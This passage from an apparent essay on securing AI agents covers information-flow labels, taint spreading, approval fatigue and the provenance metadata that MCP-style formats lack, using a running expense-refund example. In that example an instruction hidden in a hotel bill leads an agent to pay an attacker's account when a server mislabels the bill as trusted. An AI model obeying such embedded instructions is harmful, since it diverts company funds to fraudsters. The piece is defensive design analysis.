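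Dumbris's own product, MCPProxy, sorts tools into reading, writing and destructive ones and gives each group separate permissions. Dumbris argues that a proxy can also infer missing labels by monitoring whether a tool contacts the network, changes files or returns data that looks sensitive. This works even if the server describes its tools inaccurately, but the proxy can't detect activity beyond its side of the connection, such as the payments firm forwarding data from its own machines. A tool that has only read files so far could also delete one later.

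### When everything becomes tainted

The most serious practical problem is that labels spread. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this label explosion. Eventually every item carries every label, so the labels no longer distinguish them. If each item an agent reads has an independent one-in-ten chance of being untrusted, the chance that a session has included no untrusted items after 20 reads is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The set of people allowed to read the data shrinks just as quickly. If an agent summarizes contracts with two rival hotels, and each contract is readable only by the finance department and the hotel concerned, only the finance department can read the summary.

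The host can limit how far taint spreads by applying labels to smaller units. It can start a new session for each claim, so that one hotel's bill doesn't taint the next employee's refund, or label each value separately, as CaMeL does. But with smaller units, the host has to decide more often where one source ends and another begins, and a model that reads several sources together still mixes them.

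*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also suggests soft labels, which estimate how much information an output carries about each input. A summary that barely depends on a hotel's advertisement could then stay mostly trusted. Soft labels may work for confidentiality, where a small leak often does little harm, but they are riskier for integrity, because a decision to approve a fraudulent claim carries only one bit and can still cost the company the whole refund.

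Strict labels also block legitimate work. Agents sometimes need to follow outside documentation or release selected private data, and the software can't distinguish these legitimate uses from attacks. In unclear cases, it usually requires a person's approval. If every hotel claim taints its session and every tainted payment needs approval, a company with 500 claims a month creates 500 requests, nearly all of them harmless. Employees may soon approve them without looking. The payment policy above avoids this by requiring approval only for unknown accounts and amounts over €500, which are rare in legitimate claims but most likely in fraudulent ones.

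Model Context Protocol describes a disagreement among developers about how much inconvenience is acceptable. People who build autonomous agents see confirmations as a nuisance and rely on sandboxes, while large companies want more labels than exist. A sandbox can stop an agent from contacting an unknown website, but it can't distinguish a correct payment from a stolen one if both go through the same approved server. Labels are therefore worth some inconvenience for the expenses company.

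### When the label or the fact is wrong

All these systems depend on someone having assigned the labels correctly. Suppose the payments server returns the text of a hotel bill and labels it as its own data. If the company trusts the server's labels, the instruction hidden in the bill enters a trusted session, and the agent may pay the attacker's account. It is safer for the host to assign the first label itself and treat every tool result as untrusted unless the company has made an exception. Servers could then lower the trust level but not raise it.

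Exceptions need care for the same reason. If an administrator marks the whole company wiki as trusted because the finance department writes the travel policy there, everyone who can edit any page can give the agent text that is labelled as trusted. A better exception covers only particular pages, in versions that an authorised person has approved.

Even a correct label doesn't protect against a false fact. If the finance department approves the €4.00 rate by mistake, the rate file is trusted, the account is the employee's own and the €480 refund is below the limit, so every check passes. The company would need a separate check that the rate is plausible.

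### What the formats would have to supply

A host can already run information-flow control by assigning all labels itself, based on which server sent a result and which files the security team has approved. But it lacks evidence about content that other people have written, mixed or processed. The shared formats could supply this evidence if they carried six kinds of metadata, each tied by a signature to the exact text it describes.

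| Metadata | Why the host needs it | Nearest existing field |
|---|---|---|
| The publisher's verified identity, with a signature over all the text that can enter the context | To recognise text from approved publishers | A skill's free-text author; AI Catalog's signature, if the manifest includes the file's digest |
| The origin of each passage in a tool result | To separate the hotel's words from the payments firm's | None in MCP; the attribution label in SEP-1913 |
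| The permitted readers, set by the data's owner | To decide which tools may receive the data | None in MCP; the private and sensitive labels in SEP-1913, which don't list readers |
| The digests and labels of everything a file was made from | To keep a summary or saved note from losing its untrusted label | "Sources" in the Open Knowledge Format, without digests or labels; ingredients in C2PA |
| A reviewer's signed approval, with its scope and an end date | To let a reviewed item count as trusted | "Verified" in the Open Knowledge Format, which anyone can type |
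| Where a tool sends data and whether anyone can undo its effects | To choose the policy for the tool | openWorldHint, in part |

The reviewer's approval has to name its scope so that Keller can confirm the driving rate without approving any instructions in the same file.

None of these fields should contain the final label, because the company decides whom to trust. That decision belongs in the host's settings, as a rule such as "the finance department's signed files may set the driving rate, but only the payroll system may supply an account number".
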